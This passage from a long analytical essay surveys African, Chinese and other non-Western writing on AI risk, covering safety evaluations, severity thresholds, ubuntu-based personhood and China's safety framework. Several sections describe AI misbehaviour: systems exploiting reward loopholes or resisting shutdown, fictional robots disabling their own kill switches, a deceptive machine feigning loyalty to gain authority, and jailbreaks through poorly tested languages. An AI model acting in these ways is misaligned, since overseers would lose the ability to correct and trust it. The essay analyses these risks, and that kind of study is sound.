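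Only the last of these dangers depends on a machine escaping control. Most of the others could arise even if AI did exactly what its owners wanted. A reader who finds Bostrom's pi machine absurd therefore still has several reasons to worry about how capable AI becomes. The list also differs from the usual lists of present harms because Abungu and his co-authors expect each danger to grow as AI improves.

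The argument about repression is the best of the six. A ruler who orders troops to fire on a crowd needs soldiers who will obey, and sometimes they refuse or turn on the ruler. If machines replaced the soldiers, one of the oldest limits on tyranny would disappear. Abungu and colleagues point out that an AI system, if anyone can control it, is less likely to disobey out of conscience or stage a coup. Software agents could also watch dissidents continuously at little cost. One historical count found that about 25 of 45 African countries had lived under one-party or military rule by 1980, and many countries still have courts that a government can influence.

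On war, they respond to the objection that poor armies and rebel groups could not afford or operate such weapons. Foreign governments often supply weapons that a fighting force can't make. Iran, Russia and the United Arab Emirates, for example, have been accused of arming the sides in Sudan. Commercial drones can also be converted or smuggled, and prices tend to fall.

The argument about manipulation is weaker. It relies on surveys in which people in Brazil, India and South Africa trusted AI more than people in rich countries did, and on adult literacy of 66% in sub-Saharan Africa, compared with 89% worldwide. The literacy figures come from the website of a safari company's foundation. The education studies it cites are about false information, and it is a guess that their findings extend to manipulation by a very capable machine, which might fool highly educated people just as well.

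On culture, Abungu and his co-authors cite research that found OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo gave far more secular answers than GPT-3, a change the researchers attributed to human feedback. This is in tension with the 2023 paper, which stressed that people in the Global South do a lot of labelling. If Kenyans are rating the answers, the Western slant may come more from their instructions than from their own opinions.

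Their account of misalignment follows the standard one. They start from AI systems that win a game by exploiting a glitch, and argue that a far more capable system could seek resources and resist shutdown for similar reasons. They add that this would be unjust, since people would die in countries that neither built the technology nor gained much from it. They also point out that extinction would violate the care for future generations found in many communities' traditions, an objection that doesn't depend on expected-value calculations about trillions of unborn people.

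National rules would give these countries little protection. If the AI runs over the internet, its data centres may be abroad, and people can get round a block with a virtual private network, as they do in China. (The 2023 paper expressed more confidence in national law, but it was about controlling how companies train models, which is easier for a host country than controlling what its citizens use.) Abungu and his co-authors therefore want governments to act while companies are still developing the technology. They recommend expert study groups specifically on highly capable AI, national and regional policies that address its risks, and coalitions to press the companies and Western governments.

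These remedies look small next to the dangers. But African ministries say so little about frontier AI partly because few officials have time to follow it, and a study group would be a cheap way to address that.

### An institute and four other proposals

In August 2025, Abungu and Sumaya Nur Adan contributed to the white paper by Segun and colleagues, along with more than twenty others, including Rachel Adams. Adams is known for criticising AI as a new form of empire, so her participation shows that African researchers who worry about extraction and those who worry about misalignment can work together.

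The white paper divides risks into "immediate" and "remote" ones, then sorts them into three categories from the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, a review led by Yoshua Bengio. Risks from malicious use include surveillance, and the paper's example is Uganda, where police said facial recognition had helped them arrest more than 836 suspects. Malfunctions include biased software and diagnostic tools that stop working in a power cut. Systemic risks come from AI's wider effects on society, such as lost call centre jobs and the old electronics that pile up at the Agbogbloshie dump in Ghana.

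One of the headings mentions "loss of control", but the text beneath it is about drones that kill civilians, terrorists who might hijack military equipment, and private soldiers. Segun and colleagues include existential risk in their definition of AI safety and then hardly return to it. Their plan has five parts:

1. Policy on AI safety that begins with the human rights of the people most exposed to harm.
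2. An African AI Safety Institute.
3. Public education about AI, for schoolchildren as well as policymakers.
4. An early warning system for deepfakes and disinformation, with tests in more than 25 African languages.
5. A yearly African Union forum on AI safety and security, with a mandate of at least ten years.

The institute would examine models built in Africa and, if it could get the computing power, frontier models from abroad. Getting that power would be hard, because Africa has less than 1% of the world's supercomputers. The forum would track incidents, draft model laws and bargain with technology companies for all the member states. The bargaining is the most promising part, since a company that could ignore Togo might not ignore fifty governments at once. But by the white paper's count, barely a quarter of the African states measured had done anything about AI safety, so the forum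 would begin with few experienced members.

### Passing the test in the wrong country

Half a year later, Ireri, Abungu and colleagues (2026) published *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations*, a much more technical paper on how to test for the worst dangers. Its nine authors come mainly from ILINA and the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security at the University of Cape Town. Five list ILINA, five list the Hub, and four of these list both. The British and Canadian governments supported one author's contribution. They also funded the series in which the Global Center on AI Governance attacked the race to AGI, so foreign funding does not reliably predict which side a researcher takes.

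A safety evaluation tests whether an AI system could, or would, cause a particular kind of harm. Companies use the results to decide whether to release a model, and lawmakers increasingly require these evaluations. Ireri and colleagues worry that the results may not carry over to other settings, a problem they call the portability gap. A test shows how a model behaves under the conditions the test's designers thought of, and most of them work in places with steady electricity, plenty of staff and a working internet connection.

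Only 40% of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity. The region has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, while the World Health Organization considers 4.45 necessary for universal care. In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million plan to bring AI tools to 1,000 clinics in Rwanda and other African countries, partly to make up for these shortages.

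A model in those clinics might give wrong advice about an unusual fever. In a laboratory test of the same model, a doctor would read the answer, check the patient's complete records and correct the mistake. A clinic with one nurse, a long queue and no records lacks the people and equipment to catch it, so the mistake might reach the patient. A thousand clinics using the model might make the same mistake in the same week.

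Ireri and her co-authors add that essential services depend on one another. A power grid failure soon affects water, hospitals and mobile payments, and systems with little spare capacity recover slowly. All this makes the portability gap plausible, but the researchers did not test any models to measure it.

### Five per cent of what?

To decide which dangers deserve such tests, Ireri and colleagues define a severe AI risk as one that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, kill hundreds within a few weeks, or cause losses equal to 5% of a country's gross domestic product (GDP). They based these thresholds on African disasters, including the 2020 massacre at Axum in Ethiopia, where attackers killed hundreds of people in about a day, and the violence after Côte d'Ivoire's 2010 election, which killed at least 3,000 in five months.

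Their figure for deaths is close to OpenAI's, but their figure for financial damage differs from the companies'. OpenAI counts damage of hundreds of billions of dollars as severe, as did Anthropic's original 2023 policy, which the company has since rewritten. California's frontier AI law sets its threshold at more than $1 billion, and New York's at $1 billion or more.

In a $10 billion economy, 5% is $500 million, which is half of California's figure and a tiny fraction of the companies'. The table repeats this calculation with the GDP figures that Ireri and her co-authors give for two African countries and Britain. The last column uses their example of a disaster that costs $200 billion.

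| Economy | GDP | Severe loss (5% of GDP) | $200 billion as a multiple of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| São Tomé and Príncipe | $822 million | $41 million | 243 |
| Invented example | $10 billion | $500 million | 20 |
| Kenya | $130 billion | $6.5 billion | 1.5 |
| United Kingdom | $3.6 trillion | $180 billion | 0.06 |

The companies' $200 billion threshold is about 5% of GDP for a country the size of Britain. It is meaningless for São Tomé, where a disaster could destroy a century of the country's output and still cost less than that. A company using the threshold would not have to count the country's ruin as severe unless many people died or the damage spread to larger countries.

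The 5% rule, though, sets a lower threshold than California's $1 billion only in countries with a GDP below $20 billion. Kenya's threshold would be more than $6 billion, so an AI failure that cost Kenyans $3 billion would exceed the financial threshold in California's law but not the one written with Africa in mind. Evaluators could avoid this by using whichever threshold is lower.

They scale financial losses to the size of the country, but not deaths. This seems right to me in principle only if one thinks, as most people do, that a life counts equally everywhere but a lost dollar hurts more where there are fewer dollars.

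### Hazard, weakness and speed

Singh and Vale had already argued that a disaster depends on the victims' vulnerability as well as on the event. Ireri and her co-authors turn a similar idea into a procedure for examining the hazard (the source of danger), the vulnerability (the weakness that lets it do damage) and the exposure (the area of contact between them). Their example is the World Health Organization's campaign to eradicate malaria, which began in 1955. Health workers used much the same method around the world. The campaign succeeded in many regions but failed in Africa, where health services were weak and a great many people had the disease.

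For AI, the hazard might be a model that writes incitement to violence, the vulnerability might be a lack of fact-checkers in a local language, and the exposure might be the number of people the message reaches. Those people need not be online, because someone could spread the AI-written text by radio, text message or word of mouth.

Whether a risk counts as severe depends on two further criteria. The first, amplification, requires that the harm would not have crossed the threshold without frontier AI. Lawyers call this a "but-for" test. Ireri and colleagues chose it so that scarce money goes to risks where AI is the main cause.

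Taken literally, the rule produces odd results. If the threshold is 2,000 deaths, a riot that would have killed 1,900 people but kills 2,100 because of AI counts as severe. A war that would have killed 3,000 people but kills 6,000 because of AI does not count, since it would have crossed the threshold anyway. Yet AI caused 200 deaths in the riot and 3,000 in the war. Comparing only the extra deaths with the threshold would make more sense.

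The other criterion is suddenness, meaning that the harm arrives fast enough to seem like a break from what came before. Ireri and her co-authors would treat a thousand deaths spread over ten years as an effect of AI on society, which other methods should address. They reason that people can usually manage slow harm and recover from it more easily.

They then suggest ways of imagining disasters that suit common African conditions. A group with little money can begin with past emergencies in the region and ask what AI would have changed. Where few people know both AI and the local setting, outside specialists can estimate what a model will be able to do, while African health officials and conflict analysts estimate the consequences. For weak states, they recommend an engineering method that treats an accident as a failure of control. An engineer using it would ask what happens if the person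 supervising an AI agent loses the internet connection, and design the agent to stop safely without waiting for instructions.

Running the tests also costs money. Ireri and colleagues say that a project using 50 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) at $10 per million could reach $6,000 a month. At that price 50 million tokens cost $500, so the $6,000 must either assume much heavier use or be the cost for a year. Running large open models on one's own machines instead takes hardware worth $40,000 to $300,000. They suggest using a small, cheap model to sort the easy cases and paying for a frontier model only on the hard ones.

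The paper acknowledges that its procedure looks for AI that makes existing threats worse and has no method for entirely new threats. A superintelligence would be an entirely new threat, so the paper discusses misalignment separately.

### The same failure in Lagos and London

Ireri and her co-authors conclude that there probably isn't a specifically African way for AI to go wrong. To reach this conclusion, they divided the training of a model into parts and asked whether any of them is different in Africa.

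Developers everywhere use the same mathematics to adjust models during training, and they share model designs, so the same failures can occur in Lagos and London. A model rewarded for a high score may exploit a loophole that raises the score without doing the job. A model can also learn a goal that happened to match the intended one during training, then pursue it in situations where the two goals require different actions.

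Data is the harder case, because African languages, values and living conditions differ from those that dominate the training material. Ireri and her co-authors reply that every dataset is a partial sample of what humans do. When a model is used in conditions unlike those it was trained on, which specialists call distributional shift, a fault that was already present may become visible. For example, a model might refuse to help design a poison when asked in English but agree when an African user asks in a language its developers barely tested, exposing a fault it already had.

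The idea of a single human distribution behind all data is an assumption, and the group reports no experiment to support it. But the conclusion does not need to be exactly right to be useful. It means that a company can't dismiss a failure in Hausa or Amharic as a regional problem, since the same weakness may appear elsewhere under other conditions. It also weakens the objection that misalignment is a Western obsession. If the argument for misalignment works at all, it works for any machine trained in this way, whoever built it and wherever people use it. (Whether it works is a separate question, which the 2026 paper doesn't try to settle.)

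### Ordinary machines and slow violence

Liz Orembo of Research ICT Africa, who sits on the committee drafting Kenya's AI policy, thinks the whole AI safety field focuses on the wrong part of the problem. *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) distinguishes model risks from deployment risks. Model risks come from what a system can do, such as deceiving people or helping someone make a biological weapon. Deployment risks come from how institutions use a system and how people can respond.

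She calls the concerns about frontier models legitimate, but argues that a model could pass every frontier test and still do harm in a new country because the institutions around it are different. She gives three ordinary examples: a credit-scoring system that shuts out informal workers, a digital identity scheme nobody can refuse, and a welfare system with no way to appeal. She also cites a United Nations scientific panel, which reported that machine translation had rendered "antibiotics" as "insecticides".

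Orembo explains why rules from rich countries may fail elsewhere. For example, a law might require a company to publish a report on its system's faults, but this helps only where journalists read the report, a regulator investigates and a court can order compensation.

Up to this point she and Ireri's group largely agree, since both say that a safety test from one country may mislead in another. Her categories also overlap more than they seem to. The insecticide error is a fault in the model that a developer could have found before release by testing in the right language. She herself asks for African languages in international safety tests.

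They disagree about whether gradual harm can be severe. Orembo describes the harm from ordinary AI systems as "slow violence" and calls it existential for the people affected. Under the suddenness rule, such harm does not count as severe. The evaluations that Ireri and her co-authors propose would therefore miss traders who gradually lose access to loans, however many of them there were.

There is a practical case for their rule. Before a model's release, an evaluator can check in an afternoon whether it will write a call to ethnic violence in Oromo. No such test would show whether a bank's software will push market traders out of the credit system over five years, because somebody would have to follow the traders to find out. A small team doing both jobs might do neither well, and a category that included every harm would not help it choose between them. Orembo's use of "existential" has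 the same weakness as Singh and Vale's, because a government can repeal a bad welfare system.

But suddenness is a poor measure of severity. If a medical model caused one extra death a year at each of 1,000 clinics, there would be 1,000 deaths a year and 10,000 in a decade, yet no month would look unusual. Burundi's 2015 political crisis, one of the disasters Ireri and colleagues used to set their threshold, killed an estimated 700 to 1,000 people within a year.

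Their own evidence also undermines the claim that slow harm is easier to manage, which is true only if someone notices the harm and has the means to respond. They say that only about 1% of the world's health data comes from African countries and that many African states are too weak to act on known dangers. In those conditions, a slow rise in deaths could go on for years, whereas a sudden disaster would at least make the news.

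Suddenness is therefore a sensible basis for choosing how to test, but Orembo is right to resist ranking harms by it. Ireri's group wants frontier companies to revise the thresholds in their safety policies. If those companies also adopted the speed requirement, they would leave slow harms to others, and in many countries there may be nobody else to deal with them.

Orembo's remedy is close to the one in the 2025 white paper. She wants a regional safety institute under the African Union, because few of Africa's 54 countries could afford their own, and she wants local civil society groups included in it. She argues that these groups often see the harm long before anyone records it in an official report.

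## What do African philosophers make of a superintelligent machine?

African philosophers who write about very advanced AI often ask whether such a machine could be a person, and they disagree on the answer. Many hold that people become persons through their relationships, so a machine could be more intelligent than any human and still not be a person. Others leave personhood aside and ask whether the benefits of superintelligence would outweigh its drawbacks, or whether anyone should try to halt AI. Few discuss superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. They write mostly about humanlike robots, AGI or technologically enhanced people, so applying their conclusions to a far more powerful machine requires some further argument.

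### Becoming a person

The word "ubuntu" means something like "humanness". In *The Moral Standing of Social Robots*, Jecker, Atuire and Ajei (2022) find two ideas in it. One is a claim about how people come to exist as persons, which the Kenyan scholar John Mbiti expressed as "I am because we are". The other is a duty to live in harmony with the people one depends on and to care about them.

The Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti developed this into a demanding theory in 1984. He argued that a human being becomes a person only by going through rites, learning the community's rules and taking on duties, and that some people fail. Menkiti noted that English speakers can call a baby "it", and he used the same word for dead ancestors whom no living relative remembers. He thought people generally become more fully persons as they grow older.

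Kwame Gyekye, a Ghanaian philosopher, agreed with Menkiti that "person" can be a term of moral praise. When Akan speakers say somebody is a person, they mean that he or she is generous, humble and respectful. But Gyekye thought Menkiti gave the community too much power over the individual. In his more moderate view, people who behave badly are still human beings, and others still owe them certain treatment. Anyone can become a person, because anyone can do good.

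*Artificial Intelligence and African Conceptions of Personhood* (Wareham, 2023) retells how President Kenneth Kaunda of Zambia confused his guests by calling Margaret Thatcher "truly a person". They did not realise that he was paying her a great compliment. Wareham, a philosopher at Utrecht University, says Kaunda was using "person" in its maximal sense. In the minimal sense, a person is any being with the full moral status that people normally grant one another, including a right to life. Wareham knows of nobody who thinks that people lose their rights by failing to become persons in the maximal sense.

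### Could a machine belong?

Wareham asks whether AI could be a person in the minimal sense, using an account by the philosopher Thaddeus Metz. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A being is a person if it can be both a subject and an object of friendly relationships with human beings.
2. A subject thinks of itself and others as "we", works towards shared ends and cares how the others fare.
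3. An object is something that people can include in their "we", sympathise with, and help or harm.
4. If a machine consistently behaved like a subject, we should accept that it is one.
5. People already identify with robots, so a machine could be an object too.
6. So a machine could be a person.

The fourth step is the hardest to defend, because a machine might imitate care without feeling any. Wareham replies first that wrongly denying someone moral status is worse than wrongly granting it. The ancient Egyptians gave cats an extremely high status, and that did far less harm than slaveholders' refusal to treat enslaved people as equals. Wareham also replies that a convincing imitation is impractical, citing a calculation that a mindless device able to pass as human in conversation would have to store more pieces of information than there are elementary particles in the universe.

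That calculation applies to a device that looks up a stored answer to every possible conversation. Language models generate their answers from learned patterns and need far less storage. They already write convincing messages of sympathy, yet people still dispute whether they feel anything, so the second reply is much weaker now.

The first reply works well for a harmless machine but is riskier for a superintelligence. If people mistakenly recognised a dangerous machine as a person, they might hesitate to switch it off because doing so would seem like killing.

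Wareham's fifth step relies partly on audiences' sympathy for robots in films and television series such as *Blade Runner* and *Westworld*, though human actors play most of those characters. Jecker and Atuire give a better example, that of American soldiers in Iraq who awarded medals to damaged bomb-disposal robots and held funerals for them. The army still sent the robots into danger ahead of soldiers, so the soldiers' attachment did not give the machines the same standing as people.

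### Klara and Adam

Jecker and Atuire compare robots from two novels. In Kazuo Ishiguro's *Klara and the Sun*, Klara is a loyal companion to a sick girl and becomes close to her family. Newer robots have better technology, but customers never grow as fond of them.

In Ian McEwan's *Machines Like Me*, Adam is conscious and reasons about morality better than any human. He lives with a couple, Charlie and Miranda. When he discovers that Miranda once lied in court to convict a man who had raped her friend, he reports her and she goes to prison. He also gives away the money he has earned for the couple, which ruins their plan to adopt a small boy. Charlie attacks him with a hammer.

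The table shows how Jecker and Atuire judge the two robots by three ethical theories.

| Theory | What a person needs | Klara | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu | The ability to share a life with others, and virtues such as loyalty and generosity | A person | Not a person |
| Kantian ethics | Sentience, rationality and moral reasoning | Unclear | A person |
| Utilitarian ethics | Sentience, including the capacity for pleasure and pain | Unclear | A person |

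On the ubuntu view, Adam's superior mind does not help him count as a person, because he never fits into the household. Jecker and Atuire also don't think a person has to be conscious, whereas Marwala thought a machine had to be conscious to intend harm.

Their judgement of Adam is open to question, because he reported a real crime. An AI system that exposed theft in a ministry would also alienate the people it worked with, and it would be odd to hold that against the system. Jecker and Atuire partly answer this worry by saying that a robot that helped people commit terrible crimes would not be a person, however well it got on with them. Adam's case is harder because loyalty and honesty both matter, and he could not be loyal and honest at once.

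Jecker and Atuire come closest to discussing superintelligence with an imaginary robot called Klara-Q+, which relates to people better than any human could. If they had to choose between saving Klara-Q+ and saving a human being, they would save the human, other things being equal, because people judge from a human standpoint, though they would save the robot over an unreformable Hitler. This choice is hard to reconcile with the rest of their paper. If moral status depends on how well a being relates to humans, Klara-Q+ should rank above us. They also reject any arbitrary hierarchy between humans and other beings, yet they would always save the human when nothing else separates the two.

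They want human communities to keep the final say over dangerous robots. People could reprogram, restrain or destroy such a machine, though not in the brutal way Charlie did. Many AI safety researchers would agree, but they struggle with how to keep that power over a machine that resists it. In McEwan's novel, eleven of the robots disable their own kill switches.

### An ancestor for AGI

Tjabane (2025), in *Artificial Selfhood and Communal Becoming*, a master's thesis at the University of the Witwatersrand, applies Menkiti's maximal standard directly to AGI. The thesis opens "in the age of the Fourth Industrial Revolution", so the old pairing of the two ideas has reached philosophy as well. Tjabane draws four requirements from Menkiti and finds that AGI could meet only the first with any confidence:

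- **Service to the community.** Developers could program AGI to promote the common good.
- **Achievement.** AGI could perform some rites but might not learn to choose between right and wrong.
- **Growth over a lifetime.** Engineers could update its data and hardware, but that would not make it wise.
- **A spiritual tie to ancestors and the divine.** AGI is descended from earlier software, but Tjabane doubts that this amounts to a spiritual connection.

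Tjabane then proposes that AGI and African philosophy adapt to each other. Developers would build communal ethics into the machines, and philosophers would stop requiring machines to have a biological origin or a spiritual life. AGI could earn acceptance by storing oral histories or by carrying out the circumcisions in Xhosa boys' initiation with fewer injuries.

Making circumcision safer would be a benefit, but it would not make the machine a person by Menkiti's standard. The surgeon, human or artificial, only provides a service in the rite through which the boy becomes a man. Philosophers who drop the requirements that AGI cannot meet are no longer answering the question Menkiti asked.

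Much of the disagreement therefore comes from what each writer means by "person". Wareham looks for certain capacities, Jecker and Atuire look at how a robot lives with people, and Tjabane also asks about moral growth and ancestors. They imagine different machines too. Wareham's best candidate is a working copy of a human brain, which the European Union's Human Brain Project aimed to build by 2023. Nobody has built one, and a superintelligence need not resemble a brain.

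### Goodness by design

A related dispute about transhumanism is relevant to how people should design a superintelligence. The philosopher Ademola Fayemi argues that transhumanism suits Yoruba thought, in which a person's character depends on an inner self, or *inú*, that diviners can alter. He thinks biotechnology could alter it too, and that genetic engineering might even cure political corruption.

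Chimakonam (2021), in *Transhumanism in Africa*, accepts that people engineered to be good might serve the common good, but objects that they would no longer achieve personhood. Menkiti described personhood as something people can fail at, and people whose genes compelled them to do right could not fail. She also thinks morality would become trivial for them because they would lose the freedom to choose between right and wrong.

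This argument assumes a treatment that makes people morally perfect. Fayemi sometimes describes a more limited, therapeutic treatment, which could make an official less greedy and still leave him plenty of room to fail. It is also doubtful that the struggle to be good matters more than its results. If a clinic has no medicine because an official stole the money, a patient there might gladly give up the official's chance to improve by his own efforts.

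Chimakonam does not discuss AI alignment, but her reading of Menkiti implies that the safest superintelligence, one that could not choose to harm people, could never become a person, because it would have achieved nothing. To earn personhood and be treated as a fellow member of the community, a machine would have to be capable of doing wrong, and with a superintelligence that might be a risk nobody should take.

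### More intelligent at what?

Some philosophy from Africa does not draw on ubuntu. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, an anonymous draft chapter on Stellenbosch University's website, relies mainly on Western philosophers and research on animal minds. It responds to claims such as Sam Altman's in 2024 that AI will fix the climate, establish a space colony and discover all of physics. Some enthusiasts would speed up AI development, despite the energy and water it uses, in the hope that a superintelligence will later repair the climate.

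The author first objects, as Naidoo does, that intelligence does not lie on a single scale. Caterpillars, bats and chimpanzees have different abilities, each useful in its own setting, and an extra ability can be a burden if it uses energy or produces more information than the animal can sort through. We therefore have to say which abilities we mean when we call a machine "more intelligent".

This objection applies when a machine is better than people at some skills and worse at others. Suppose a person scores 5 out of 10 at planning, chemistry and persuasion. A machine that scores 9 at all three is more intelligent however we weight the skills. If it scores 9, 9 and 2 instead, it leads 20 to 15 when the skills count equally, but trails 24 to 25 when persuasion counts three times as much. The objection has little effect on Bostrom's definition, which requires a machine to be much better than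 us in practically every field. It is a bigger problem for people who assume that a system with some superhuman skills will soon have all the others.

The author then argues that a machine with every possible kind of intelligence might solve any problem that has a solution, but that nobody knows how to build one, and its calculations could take too long to help with climate change. A more limited machine is more likely, but it might lack whatever ability the problem requires. To find solutions that people have missed, it would also need the freedom to set its own goals, and it could adopt goals that are bad for us. So a weaker version of the alignment problem remains even without an all-powerful machine.

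The draft's account of what AI can't do is out of date. Its latest sources are from 2024, and, like Marwala's 2020 article, it describes systems that match or beat people only at specific tasks. That description no longer fits general-purpose models or the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Their wider range does not prove that they have wisdom or social skill, but sceptics need newer evidence of their limits.

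The point about climate change does not depend on the state of the technology. Such problems are hard to solve partly because countries and companies act in their own short-term interest, and a cleverer plan may not persuade them to stop. A superintelligence might find cheap clean energy, which would make agreement easier, but that benefit is uncertain, while the damage from the extra emissions is certain. The chapter goes too far in saying that the attempt to build a superintelligence could cause human extinction through climate change. It demands extraordinary evidence from enthusiasts but gives no figure for how much AI adds to warming.

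### An African case against a pause

In *Ancient Wisdom, African Philosophy, and Future Technology*, Kassa (2025), a theologian at Villanova University in the United States, uses African thought to oppose any moratorium on AI. He begins with Kemetic cosmology, the ancient Egyptian account of the universe. In the texts he cites, the god Atum develops himself into the world together with his twin children, Shu (life) and Tefnut (order, or *ma'at*). Kassa concludes that Egyptians saw gods, people and the things people made as parts of one sacred whole.

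Kassa finds a similar unity in ubuntu. The root *ntu* refers to a vital force that takes four forms: human beings (*muntu*), things (*kintu*), place and time (*hantu*), and ways of being (*kuntu*). The Rwandan philosopher Alexis Kagame described *kintu* as being without intelligence. Kassa thinks AI has changed this and made technology an intelligent part of the whole. He believes that halting any part, "even momentarily", would upset the balance that sustains the others.

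That does not follow from the idea that everything is connected. A tumour is connected to the rest of the body, and a surgeon who stops it growing protects the whole. Kassa's own account of *ma'at* could even support a pause, since he says that it keeps the gods' creativity within the limits of everyone's well-being. If that limit applies to Atum, it should presumably apply to engineers in California too.

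Kassa argues mainly against Geoffrey Hinton, who fears that AI may take control from people. (As Kassa acknowledges, Hinton did not sign the 2023 letter calling for a pause, because he thought China would carry on anyway.) Kassa replies that an intelligent machine will know what human beings know, that all things belong together, so nobody need fear that AI will destroy humanity. But Bostrom's orthogonality thesis allows for a machine that knows this and still pursues goals that harm people. Kassa himself says that people have long exploited one another and the natural world, so this knowledge has not been enough to stop them.

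Kassa is more convincing about where bad goals might come from. He argues that an AI system that pursues a narrow objective at everyone else's expense is repeating the way people already treat one another and nature. For example, a company that trains a model only to keep users online has chosen the narrow goal itself. This explains some harmful systems, but a well-meaning team could still build a machine that learned the wrong goal by accident.

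### Is ubuntu a buzzword?

Kassa draws on the same tradition as Jecker and Atuire but gives the opposite advice about stopping a dangerous machine, which raises the question of how much either argument depends on ubuntu. Afrika Techno Policy's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025), a blog post that the University of Cape Town republished, complains that papers on AI ethics often describe a problem such as bias, introduce ubuntu as the alternative to Western individualism, and praise care and solidarity without showing what anyone should do differently.

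The complaint is fair to much of Kassa's article, where Kassa mostly assumes harmony. It is less fair to Jecker and Atuire, who use ubuntu to reach a different conclusion about Adam from the one they expect a Kantian or a utilitarian to reach.

A second criticism is that talk of harmony can hide who holds power. According to Afrika Techno Policy, Mensah and van Wynsberghe (2025) argue that patriarchal interpretations of ubuntu may add to women's marginalisation. This matters for Menkiti's theory because Tjabane says a community's elders decide who deserves to be called a person. If the elders are mostly men, women may have to meet standards they had no part in setting. Tjabane's example of a rite that AGI could assist is a rite for boys.

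Mensah and van Wynsberghe would keep ubuntu but rework it through African feminist ethics, paying attention to care, unequal power and people harmed by technology, such as women who farm near mines and electronic waste sites. This answers the charge that ubuntu must be patriarchal, since a tradition can change. The blogger admires their work but thinks it gives too little detail about the institutions that would put it into practice.

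### Goals and relationships

The argument about misaligned goals is a good test of whether ubuntu makes a difference. Almost any ethical theory would condemn a machine that destroyed humanity to calculate pi. Adam's case is more revealing because his goals seem good. Jecker and Atuire suppose that he gave away the money because he calculated that this would do the most good, but it wrecked the lives of the people closest to him. A relational ethic would count that as a failure even if his calculation was correct. Developers would then have to check both whether a machine's overall goal is benign and how it treats the particular people who depend on it.

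Menkiti's theory could also guide decisions about how much power to give a machine. If people earn standing slowly, by carrying out their duties, a new AI system should start with little authority and gain more only as it proves reliable. This would slow Good's intelligence explosion, in which each machine designs a better one. Each new machine would start as an "it", without the trust people had placed in its designer, because it would have no record of its own. People would need time to judge it before it built anything.

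A deceptive machine could exploit such a system. Superintelligence includes exceptional social skill, so a machine with a hidden goal might act loyally for years while it gained authority. According to research on robot carers cited by Jecker and Atuire, expressive behaviour matters more than inner states. Such behaviour may be enough to comfort a patient, but it would not distinguish Klara from a machine pretending to be like her. Overseers would need to examine how the machine reaches its decisions, which may become harder given Galetti's worry about hidden reasoning.

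Even an honest machine would need a way to determine which community's values to follow. If it enforced local norms as strictly as some readings of Menkiti allow, it could please most of a village while making life unbearable for a woman who refused to obey her husband. Gyekye's communitarianism would protect her more because it gives more weight to individual rights.

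## How is superintelligence discussed in China, India and Latin America?

Chinese companies build some of the world's most capable AI models. Chinese officials write openly about machines that might escape human control, but seldom call them superintelligent. The word became an issue between Beijing and Washington in September 2026, when President Trump adopted it as a new name for all AI. India's government and Brazil's legislators have focused on using AI and on its current effects on people. There is much less evidence for India and Latin America than for China, especially about what researchers and newspapers there say.

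### A warning in an official framework

On 15 September 2025 the Chinese government published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a list of AI's dangers and possible responses. According to Science and Technology Daily's *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025), officials drafted it with research organisations and leading companies. The framework replaces a 2024 version, grades risks by level and provides for regular updates to the countermeasures.

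The framework's drafters write that AI might one day make a sudden leap, that self-awareness "cannot be ruled out", and that systems might then try to break free of human control, according to China Daily. Sheehan and Singer (2025) call the framework a comprehensive account of how China's technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risks. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, they see growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and loss of control.

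This goes further than the African Union's strategy, which treats a system as safe if outsiders cannot break into it. But the Chinese drafters link the danger to self-awareness, as Marwala linked it to consciousness. A regulator watching for self-awareness might miss a system that pursued the wrong goal without being self-aware.

The same framework also covers dangers that, according to critics, the existential-risk narrative hides. The drafters expect labour to lose value as capital, technology and data come to dominate the economy, a prediction close to Mbali Hlophe's warning to South Africans. They also say that disorderly construction of data centres is using up electricity, land and water. In Western debate, different camps tend to raise existential risk and these other dangers, and they argue over which should come first. The Chinese framework includes both, but listing dangers doesn't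 show which ones get money and staff.

China's internet regulator says the country's AI safety governance framework should make AI "safe, trustworthy, and controllable", according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. "Controllable" could mean that people can correct or switch off a machine, or that the state can control AI companies and what their products tell the public. China's rules for chatbots already require the second kind. A model that refuses every question the government dislikes could still have a goal its makers haven't noticed.

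Translation adds to the difficulty, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". An official who uses it might mean an AI beyond human control, a foreign hacker or a threat to the ruling party. The Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026) reported that the head of the Ministry of State Security called in September 2026 for a system to prevent and manage "AI security risks". Since the ministry is an intelligence service, the phrase probably covers much more than misalignment.

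### Scientists who warn and companies that build

Some prominent Chinese scientists have supported the existential-risk narrative for years, so it would be odd to call it purely Western. Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences both signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. In July 2025 Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, joined Geoffrey Hinton and others in Shanghai to call for firm international limits on what AI systems may do.

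Others want China to build AGI as soon as it can. In 2023 Zhu Song-Chun, who runs an AGI institute in Beijing, urged the government to make AGI a national project, as it had done with nuclear weapons and satellites. He doubts that large language models, the method most companies use, will lead to AGI.

In September 2025, Eddie Wu, the head of the technology company Alibaba, went further and told a company conference that AGI was only a beginning. He said the final aim was artificial superintelligence, which would arrive when AI systems could improve themselves. Wu was describing Good's intelligence explosion, but he presented it as a reason to invest in data centres.

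Government policy is more practical than either Zhu's plan or Wu's. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI Plus" plan to bring AI into industry, science, public services and daily life. Its target is for more than 70% of potential users to have adopted AI agents and new smart devices by 2027. Like 4IR thinking in African governments, the plan treats AI as a technology to spread quickly through the economy, but China can supply much of that technology itself.

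The State Council's AI Plus plan gives the drafters of the safety framework more to worry about, even if no Chinese company ever gets close to Wu's goal of superintelligence. As factories and hospitals depend more on AI agents, those agents could do more damage if they stopped following instructions.

### "Fear-mongering"

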